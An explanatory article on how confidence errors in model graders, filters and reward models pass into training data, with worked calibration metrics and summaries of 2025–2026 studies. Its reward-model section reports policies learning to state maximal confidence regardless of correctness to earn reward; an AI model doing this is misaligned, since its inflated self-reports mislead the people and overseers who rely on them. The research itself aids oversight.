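# How confidence errors compound when models grade, filter and train other models

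## What is a confidence error, and how does it enter training?

Large language models increasingly help train other language models. One model writes answers to thousands of questions, another grades them, a program keeps the answers with good grades, and a third model learns from those. Several of these steps depend on *confidence*, the probability a model assigns to being right. A confidence error is a mismatch between that probability and the share of answers that are right. A model is overconfident on a set of answers if its average confidence is higher than the share that are right.

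An overconfident answer in conversation misleads the person who reads it, and the damage may end there. But when a pipeline uses a model's confidence to choose or label training data, it can pass the error on to the next model. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) list grading by models, synthetic data (training data written by a model) and data filtering among the practices that rely on confidence without checking it. They also reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported whether confidence matched accuracy.

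### Where the number comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The most direct measure of confidence uses those probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the measure is the largest of the probabilities for the letters A to D, after rescaling them to sum to one. For a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities, usually corrected for length because otherwise every long answer would look doubtful.

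One can also ask the model for a percentage, or ask it the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. If seven agree, the confidence is 0.7. This method relies on the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025). But a model can also make the same mistake all ten times.

These measures often disagree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared them on 23 variants of open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched accuracy best, agreement among samples came next, and stated percentages, which tended to be multiples of five, did worst. On free-form answers, token probabilities were no longer the best measure, because a sentence's probability depends partly on how fluent it is.

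Even a single measure of confidence can give very different values for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the text that preceded it when they read its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probabilities or the model's stated confidence looked better calibrated. A claim that a model is overconfident therefore means little unless we know how the researchers measured its confidence.

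### Calibration, worked by hand

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the standard illustration, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions should be correct if each has a confidence of 0.8. Formally, a model is calibrated when P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p. Calibration is a property of sets of answers, so no single answer can show that a model is calibrated.

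Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.7, and two of those are right. Its mean confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.6. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls mean confidence minus accuracy the calibration gap. Here the gap is +0.2, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

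To compute expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The answers at 0.9 confidence have an accuracy of 0.8, a difference of 0.1, and those at 0.7 have an accuracy of 0.4, a difference of 0.3. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

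The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It doesn't require bins, and lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.9 contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 0.7 the contributions are 0.09 and 0.49. With four right and one wrong at 0.9, and two right and three wrong at 0.7, the total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.50. Dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.25.

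Discrimination, a different property, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, pairs every right answer with every wrong one and gives the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer ranks higher in 12, ties in 10 and ranks lower in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

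Now keep the same ten answers, six of them right, and change only the confidence.

| Confidence on the ten answers | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.7 on five | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| The same, softened with a temperature of 2 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 on five, 0.4 on five | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

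All four rows would tie on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. The bottom row also shows a weakness of ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A model can reach an ECE of zero by setting its confidence in every answer to its overall accuracy, which doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The Brier score penalises a model for doing this.

Real models differ in the same way. On the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same accuracy, 0.749 and 0.745, but ECEs of 0.078 and 0.141. Not every model is overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of the benchmark's question types. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a median ECE of only 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 across 15 labelling tasks.

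The *temperature* in the table's second row is a single number that scales all of a model's confidence up or down. For a yes/no probability, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. With T = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.7 becomes about 0.60. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that for a question with a fixed set of options, a higher temperature always raises entropy, the spread of the probabilities over those options. The options keep the same order, so the model's chosen answer and its accuracy do not change.

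Changing the temperature also preserves most of the confidence ranking between questions. With two options per question, it cannot change the ranking. With more options it can, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that this affects very few inputs. In its worked example, a temperature of 3 lowers one answer's confidence from 0.576 to 0.411 and another's from 0.512 to 0.428, so the second answer now ranks higher.

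Adjusting the temperature therefore works well when a model is uniformly too confident, but poorly when it is confident about the wrong things. In the ten-answer example, no temperature can lower 0.7 to the correct 0.4, because changing the temperature cannot move a yes/no probability from above one half to below it.

### From a misstated number to a wrong verdict

A *grader* is any model or program whose verdict on an answer affects what happens next. It can give a wrong verdict, by passing a wrong answer or failing a right one. It can also misstate its confidence, for example by assigning a 0.85 probability of being right to each of a set of answers of which only 55% are right. A grader can give wrong verdicts even when its confidence is accurate. If a perfectly calibrated grader passes every answer to which it assigns 0.55, about 45% of those answers will be wrong, as its stated confidence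 implies.

Take a pool of 1,000 generated answers, of which 600 are right, and a calibrated grader that sorts them like this:

| Grader's confidence that the answer is right | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 400 | 220 | 180 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 20 | 180 |

A filter that keeps every answer scored above 0.8 lets through 400 answers, 40 of them wrong. Suppose the grader is overconfident about the middle row and assigns it 0.85. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so AUROC does too. But the filter now keeps 800 answers, 220 of them wrong, so the grader's overconfidence has led it to accept 180 more wrong answers.

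Doubt can also disappear when the grader is calibrated, because many pipelines discard the probability and keep only the verdict. A *judge*, a language model prompted to assess answers, typically ends with a yes or a no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes that verdict as a one-bit version of the underlying probability, which loses most of the information about ranking. With a cut-off of 0.5, the calibrated grader passes all 800 answers in the top two rows of the table and labels them 1, including those it judged only 55% likely to be right. Read as confidence, the labels put accuracy at 100%, but only 580 answers, or 72.5%, are right. The calibration gap therefore grows from zero for the grader's probabilities to 0.275 for its labels.

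### Three routes into training

In a simple pipeline, a generator writes answers, a grader scores them, and a filter discards those with low scores. A *student*, the model in training, then learns from the rest. In the next round, the student becomes the generator, and sometimes the grader too. Confidence can enter this loop as a threshold, as a label or weight, or as a reward.

A confidence threshold decides which data the student is trained on, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) studies a safety judge that hands a response to a delegate judge whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off. If the main judge confidently passes a harmful response as safe, the delegate never checks it. Thresholds also work badly with coarse confidence scores, because many answers share the same score and a small change in the cut-off can remove all of them at once. In one comparison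 in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 39.7% of examples when using a coarse score and 28.1% when using a finer one.

The student is trained to match its labels. If the label is t and the student's probability is q, the usual loss is −t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = t. A soft label of 0.55 therefore pulls q towards 0.55, while a hard label of 1 keeps pulling it towards 1. Weighting a hard label by the grader's confidence of 0.55 changes the loss to −0.55 log q, which makes the pull weaker but is still smallest at q = 1.

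A student model can learn appropriate confidence from hard labels. If 55 of 100 similar answers are labelled 1 and 45 are labelled 0, the student's best single prediction for them is still 0.55. It learns to be overconfident when a cut-off labels all 100 as 1, or when a filter removes the answers labelled 0.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives some evidence for soft labels, though its labellers were people. It compared students trained on the full spread of annotators' labels with students trained on a single label per item. On ChaosNLI, a language dataset on which annotators often disagree, training on the full spread raised the correlation between the annotators' disagreement and the student's entropy from 0.130 to 0.284. A model grader's verdict can also leave out usable information. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a small classifier applied to a judge's internal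 activations produced better preference labels for training than the judge's verdicts did.

A reward is a score that training pushes the student to raise. In the set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge outputs True or False for each criterion, and the student earns that criterion's full reward or nothing. Applied to the pool, a scheme like this would reward answers at 0.55 exactly as much as answers at 0.90. The alternative that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) proposes is a reward whose value can be taken literally: about 80% of the responses that score 0.8 should be correct, and this should stay true as the student changes. That is a demanding standard, given that the same paper calls judges read from their token probabilities badly overconfident. (A reward can also target the student's stated confidence, for instance by penalising its squared distance from correctness.)

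Finer scores can help even without calibration. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared True/False verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards, and the ratings led to better student models in 10 of 16 comparisons. Part of the reason is that the training algorithm compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. When all the scores are the same, the student learns nothing from them, and this is more likely with only two possible verdicts.

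### Compounding, inheritance and correction

An error that enters training once does not always grow in later rounds. We can track it by measuring each round's model on the same set of questions and calculating its calibration gap, G, which is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. For an overconfident model, G starts above zero. The error *compounds* if G increases from round to round. We call it *inheritance* if G stays the same and *correction* if G shrinks towards zero.

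Suppose the model that generated the 1,000 answers had a mean confidence of 0.70 and got 600 right, a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. If its successors also get 600 right, gaps of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.19 over three rounds would be compounding, 0.10 each time would be inheritance, and 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 would be correction. A gap that jumps from 0.10 to 0.19 and stays there is harmful, but the error was added once and then inherited. Hard labels could cause such a jump in one round, so more rounds are needed to tell whether the gap keeps growing.

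The gap can grow because confidence rises while accuracy stays the same, or because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, and the two cases need different remedies. A correction can overshoot and leave the model underconfident, with G below zero. Because G is an average, opposite errors can cancel. For example, a model that assigns 0.5 confidence to five answers, four of them right, and 0.7 to another five, two of them right, has a gap of zero but an ECE of 0.30.

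Growth in overconfidence is also hard to measure when the starting model is already very confident. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran a loop without a grader, in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 3,000 questions and trained on its own answers for five rounds. On 600 separate test questions, the model began with an accuracy of 0.573 and a mean confidence of 0.963. Confidence that high has almost no room to rise, so the raw gap between confidence and accuracy could barely register further sharpening. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the starting model first, using a temperature of about 10.5 fitted on half of the test questions. They then applied the same temperature to the final model and measured its gap on the other half.

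## How overconfident are the models that grade?

A judge's calibration works like any other model's, except that its confidence is in a verdict. We can't tell from its calibration gap whether its mistakes were accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, and an overconfident judge can also be too strict. To know how a judge affects training data, we need to know both how confident it is in its verdicts and which mistakes it makes.

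### Confidence in verdicts

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 2025 and earlier on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The judge has to pick the better answer. The study measured each judge's confidence from a stated score, from the votes of ten samples and, for some models, from token probabilities.

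| Judge | Accuracy (stated-confidence runs) | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.14 | – |
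| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The less accurate judges were generally worse calibrated. Calibration also depends heavily on how confidence is measured. Claude Sonnet 4 had the same accuracy whether it stated a percentage or voted ten times, but voting almost doubled its ECE. We would expect this if its ten votes nearly always agreed, because its confidence would then be close to 1 while its accuracy stayed at 0.64.

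Part of the measured gap in the bottom rows may come from the scoring. Mistral-Nemo scored 20%, although guessing between two answers would be right half the time. A judge could score this low if the test marks it wrong whenever it changes its choice after the two answers swap places. In that case, its confidence in a single choice would be compared with its accuracy on a stricter test.

These models are now old, and there are fewer measurements on 2026 judges, but most of them still find overconfidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested judges on spotting false or unsupported statements. GPT-6 Luna's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.18 and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.16, with ECEs of 0.187 and 0.157. Both ECEs are less than half of GPT-4o's on JudgeBench, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to show much about progress. Four specialised *decision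 models*, which return a label and its probabilities without writing any text, were only mildly overconfident. Across the decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the model for 15%, so a judge's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another.

A judge's confidence can also fail to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide whether documents were relevant to a search query, and measured their confidence from token probabilities. On yes/no decisions, every model's average confidence was above 95% on both right and wrong verdicts. Rejecting verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would catch few of such a judge's mistakes.

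Many pipelines can't read token probabilities. Of the three leading closed model families, only GPT models still return them, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Claude never did, and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. To get a confidence estimate from either, a developer has to ask the model for a percentage or pay for repeated samples.

A model can state high confidence in its answer even when every option is wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to choose the legal holding (the rule that a court case established) that fits a passage, and included items where no option was correct. The model still picked a holding in 60% of those items, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. The task was question answering rather than grading, but a judge choosing the best of several answers is in a similar position when all of them are wrong.

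Current models differ in how overconfident they are when they answer questions themselves. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the task. But across models from six labs, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of about 80% or more. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated.

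### Which mistakes judges make

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on each of 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback, marking each comment valid or invalid. To check these judgments, human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. The experts found about 7.5% of those comments invalid, because they suggested something incorrect or referred to code that did not exist in the student's program.

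Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments (their *true positive rate*) but also passed more than 75% of the invalid ones (their *false positive rate*). The Youden index, J, is the first rate minus the second, and it is zero when a verdict carries no information. With rates of 0.96 and 0.75, J is 0.21.

Only 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge can miss most of them and still have high overall accuracy. A judge that is right about 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones gets 90.7% of its verdicts right (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), which is less than the 92.5% it would get by passing every comment.

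The same rates cause larger errors when more of the answers are wrong. In the pool of 1,000 answers from the previous section, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The judge passes 96% of the right answers, which is 576, and 75% of the wrong ones, which is 300. It therefore passes 876 answers, or 87.6%, when only 60% are right. If a developer uses the judge as a filter, it removes 124 answers and lowers the share of wrong ones only from 40% to 34%.

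Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception. It caught more of the invalid comments than any other judge (53.5%), but it also passed the fewest valid ones (83.8%). On the pool of 1,000, it would discard 97 right answers and keep 503 right and 186 wrong ones, so 27% of the kept answers would be wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that the model was excellent at writing feedback, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at judging it. Using several judges doesn't remove the problem, since more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14.

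Not every judge is this lenient. The Singapore rates come from one task and older models, and Jain and colleagues note that a judge's ability to spot errors may vary with the difficulty of the problem and the kind of error. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compared newer judges with human experts and found that the judges wrongly failed items more often than they wrongly passed them. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 1.3 items for every item it wrongly passed, and for the Claude and Gemini judges the ratio was above three. GPT-5.4's pass rate was 66.3%, close to the experts' 67.7%. These judges used a rubric, a list of specific requirements for each answer, which may explain part of the difference because it left them less need to rely on a general impression.

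### With and without a reference answer

The same applies to a reference answer, a known correct answer that the judge can compare with the one it is grading. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages with and without a reference in the prompt. Without one, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts in some settings. The changes generally agreed with a sample of human annotations, so most of them were probably corrections.

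Judge models also give generous numerical ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated single responses without a reference, and their ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most responses looking strong in isolation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on prose without a reference, every language-model judge it tested was confident, even though its accuracy in picking the better text was near chance.

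*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. On the same 500 pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. The corresponding Youden indices are 0.29, 0.70 and 0.84. Some of the gain arises because a correct answer often just repeats the reference. References can also do harm if many answers are acceptable. When the judge assessed summaries, giving it one reference summary made it mark some correct sentences as wrong, although this effect was small and depended on the scoring method.

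A judge may also rely on its own knowledge when that conflicts with the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) traces some failures in grading question answering to this problem.

Unfortunately, judges are most useful for tasks such as essays, advice and open-ended research, which often have no single correct answer to give the judge as a reference. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, a program can compare the student's answer with it, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found this kind of comparison more precise than any other check it measured.

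### Hard questions and easy ones

A model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six question sets in a preregistered study, with the analysis plan published in advance. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from a law-school admission test but, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

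Those tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at which they will die. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability. The models were overconfident for the 1-year range, with an average confidence of 34.2% when the correct figure was 9.6%. They were underconfident for the 20-year range, where their average confidence was 80.5% and the correct figure was 92.0%.

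Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect* and found it in people long before anyone tested language models. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence, so overconfidence grows.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence rose as LifeEval questions became harder. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence stayed the same as questions got harder. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others, and it was almost exactly 1 for Claude Haiku 3, one of the oldest. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may be smaller in current judges, but it probably hasn't vanished. In the 2026 hallucination study, the decision models' average gap was 0.07 on factual contradictions but 0.14 on the type of error where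 their confidence was worst at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

One of the six question sets was a grading task. The models saw about 1,800 questions with ready-made answers, roughly half of them deliberately false, and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. They were overconfident here too, on average rating the answers as more likely to be correct than they were.

Developers want to train on problems near the limit of the student's ability. Problems that the student always solves or always fails are of little use, because all its responses get the same score. If the judge is about as capable as the student, the most useful problems are also hard for the judge, and its confidence is likely to be most inflated on them.

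Hard problems also leave more wrong answers for the judge to catch. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 answers are right, and the judge still passes 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, the Singapore rates. It then passes 192 right answers and 600 wrong ones, so 76% of the filtered data is wrong. This optimistically assumes that the judge is as good on hard problems as on easy ones.

The hard-easy effect also limits simple corrections. On LifeEval, lowering a model's confidence on every question would reduce its overconfidence on the 1-year questions, where the gap was +0.25, but worsen its underconfidence on the 20-year questions, where the gap was −0.12. A developer who tests a judge on a mix of easy and hard problems could find almost no average gap even if the judge is badly overconfident on the problems that matter most for training.

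### Why confidence runs high

Some of the overconfidence comes from *instruction tuning*, the training that turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that follows requests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. In Qwen3-30B, ECE went from 0.04 in the base model to 0.11 after tuning and 0.14 with the template. One suspected reason for the increased overconfidence is that reward models give higher scores to confident wording.

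The researchers then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer because the answer appears to be its own. They showed the model a question and put one of its four options either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given that answer, or in the user's message. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct, reading its confidence from the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage or a choice among seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". They repeated this for all four options, so both placements were tested on the same answers, three quarters of which were wrong.

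Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and nearly 27 for the phrases. The paper's headline figure of up to 26% comes from the phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, though it was usually smaller and in a few cases close to zero.

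The models hadn't written these answers, so the effect can't have come from recognition of their own style or recall of their reasoning. The answer's position in the conversation was enough to produce it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own process of generating answers, and so assumes it had good reason for any answer it appears to have given.

This suggests a simple fix: present the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU this lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on how confidence was measured, and required no retraining. But it doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from about 135% to 243% when they appeared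 as the user's.

In training pipelines, the bias should matter most when a model checks its own answer within the same conversation. A separate judge usually receives the answer as text in the user's message, so the fix is already in place. This is consistent with *Legal Research Bench*, which found no sign that judges were lenient towards models from their own provider.

Developers could measure all of this before releasing a model, but none of the nine reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed included calibration, though they gave scores on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did document how training on human feedback affected calibration, but later releases did not continue the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

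Without published figures, anyone who wants to filter data by a judge's confidence has to calibrate the judge on their own labelled examples. In *Commit or Abstain?*, rejecting every answer that GPT-6 Luna gave with less than 90% stated confidence removed many of its wrong answers. But a developer would have needed a set of questions with known answers to learn that the cut-off should be that high.

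## Do reward models teach overconfidence?

Unlike a judge, which writes text, a reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs only a number. Developers then train another model to produce responses that score higher. Reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, and the models trained with them usually become more confident. The size of the increase depends on the details of the training, and the most thorough experiment used small models from 2024.

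### From preferences to rewards

Training a reward model starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model has marked one response in each pair as better. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into the probability that the first response is preferred. If the scores are equal, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, so training pushes the scores apart. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right. The labels record which response someone preferred, which isn't always the correct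 one.

Researchers call the model that learns from these scores the *policy*. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the policy close to its starting point. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one.

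Training can turn a reward model's slight preference for high stated confidence into a much stronger preference in the policy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to end an answer with "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 3", and the reward model scores the first ending 0.3 points higher. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of "Confidence: 9" after training are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

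A reward model can pick up such a preference from patterns in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied this for features such as list formatting and jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to vary one feature at a time. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. They didn't test stated confidence, but a preference for it could arise in the same way. If sure-sounding responses win more often because they are more often right, a reward model may learn to reward the tone itself.

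### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

Developers met a related problem when they replaced human labels with a model's. In their 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a feedback model compare two responses against a written principle, and used the probability it assigned to each response as the label for training a preference model. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, it usually stated which response was better in its reasoning, so the probabilities were close to 0% or 100% and poorly calibrated. Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40% and 60%, and reported that the trained policies gave more extreme responses without the clamp.

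The clamp helps because of how the loss treats soft labels. With a soft label t, the loss is smallest when σ(d) = t, which means a score difference of ln(t/(1 − t)). That difference is 4.6 points for a label of 0.99 but only 0.41 for a label of 0.60, so clamping shrinks the effect of a confident wrong label about elevenfold. But it shrinks the effect of confident right labels just as much, and it makes a label of 0.65 identical to one of 0.99. The clamp therefore doesn't calibrate the labels, and if the feedback model is right 90% of the time, it leaves them badly underconfident.

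### The same answer with a higher number

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) directly tested whether reward models prefer responses that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each. Low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10. A prompt explained the scale.

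In the cleanest comparison, each reward model scored two copies of the same response, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. The models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better response had the low rating and the worse response had the high one, the models picked the worse response much more often than they had without ratings. The preference for high ratings weakened but persisted when the researchers removed the prompt that explained the scale.

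Leng and colleagues also compared existing models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and another with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. The models' stated confidence was spread over much of the scale before this training and clustered near the top afterwards.

They then ran PPO themselves on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. In one version, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, and the ordinary reward model scored the answer and the stated confidence together. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without reasoning first. The last two rows are the fixes described below. The third column adds accuracy to ECE, which gives the mean stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every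 bin and an upper limit on it otherwise.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy + ECE | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| PPO, no confidence requests | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Calibrated reward model | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Running-average adjustment | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The paper says these experiments show that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but its results for Llama3-8B are more mixed. PPO without confidence requests lowered ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons (six datasets, each with and without reasoning). On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by almost five percentage points and confidence by only about one, which narrowed the gap between them. On Mistral-7B, ECE changed by less than 0.02 on every dataset when the model answered without reasoning.

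Calibration worsened much more when the reward model was shown the stated confidence. ECE on Llama3-8B was then higher than before PPO in 9 of the 12 comparisons. On grade-school mathematics, where accuracy was 10%, and on object counting, both again without reasoning, accuracy and ECE added up to 1.000 and AUROC was exactly 0.5. We would see these figures if the policy had stated a confidence of 10 out of 10 every time.

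So the reward model did teach overconfidence here, mainly when training gave the policy a chance to earn reward by stating a high number.

### Two repairs

The first repair retrains the reward model. Each pair becomes four examples, because both the chosen and the rejected response appear once with high confidence and once with low confidence. The loss is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

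The first term trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen response, and the second trains it to prefer low confidence on the rejected one. Neither term compares the two responses, so the method starts from a reward model that can already do that. The method also needs pairs that differ clearly in quality. Some rejected mathematics solutions reach the same correct answer as the chosen one by a different path, and the loss would then reward low confidence in a correct answer. Leng and colleagues filtered out such pairs where the data included quality scores, but several datasets had no scores, so they sampled from those at random.

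The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training program uses its score. The program removes the stated confidence from the response before scoring, so the number can't influence the score r. It then computes

adjusted reward = r + w(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, w is 2, and m is a running average of recent scores. After each batch, the new m is 0.1 times the batch's mean score plus 0.9 times the old m.

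Suppose m was 1.0 and the latest batch averages 2.0, so m becomes 1.1. A response with a score of 1.5 is above m, so it counts as better than average. If the policy stated a confidence of 0.9, the adjusted reward is 1.5 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.82. If it stated 0.2, the reward is 1.5 + 2 × 0.4 × (−0.3) = 1.26. For a response with a score of 0.6, which is below m, the lower confidence gets the higher reward. The reward is 0.20 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.90 at a confidence of 0.2.

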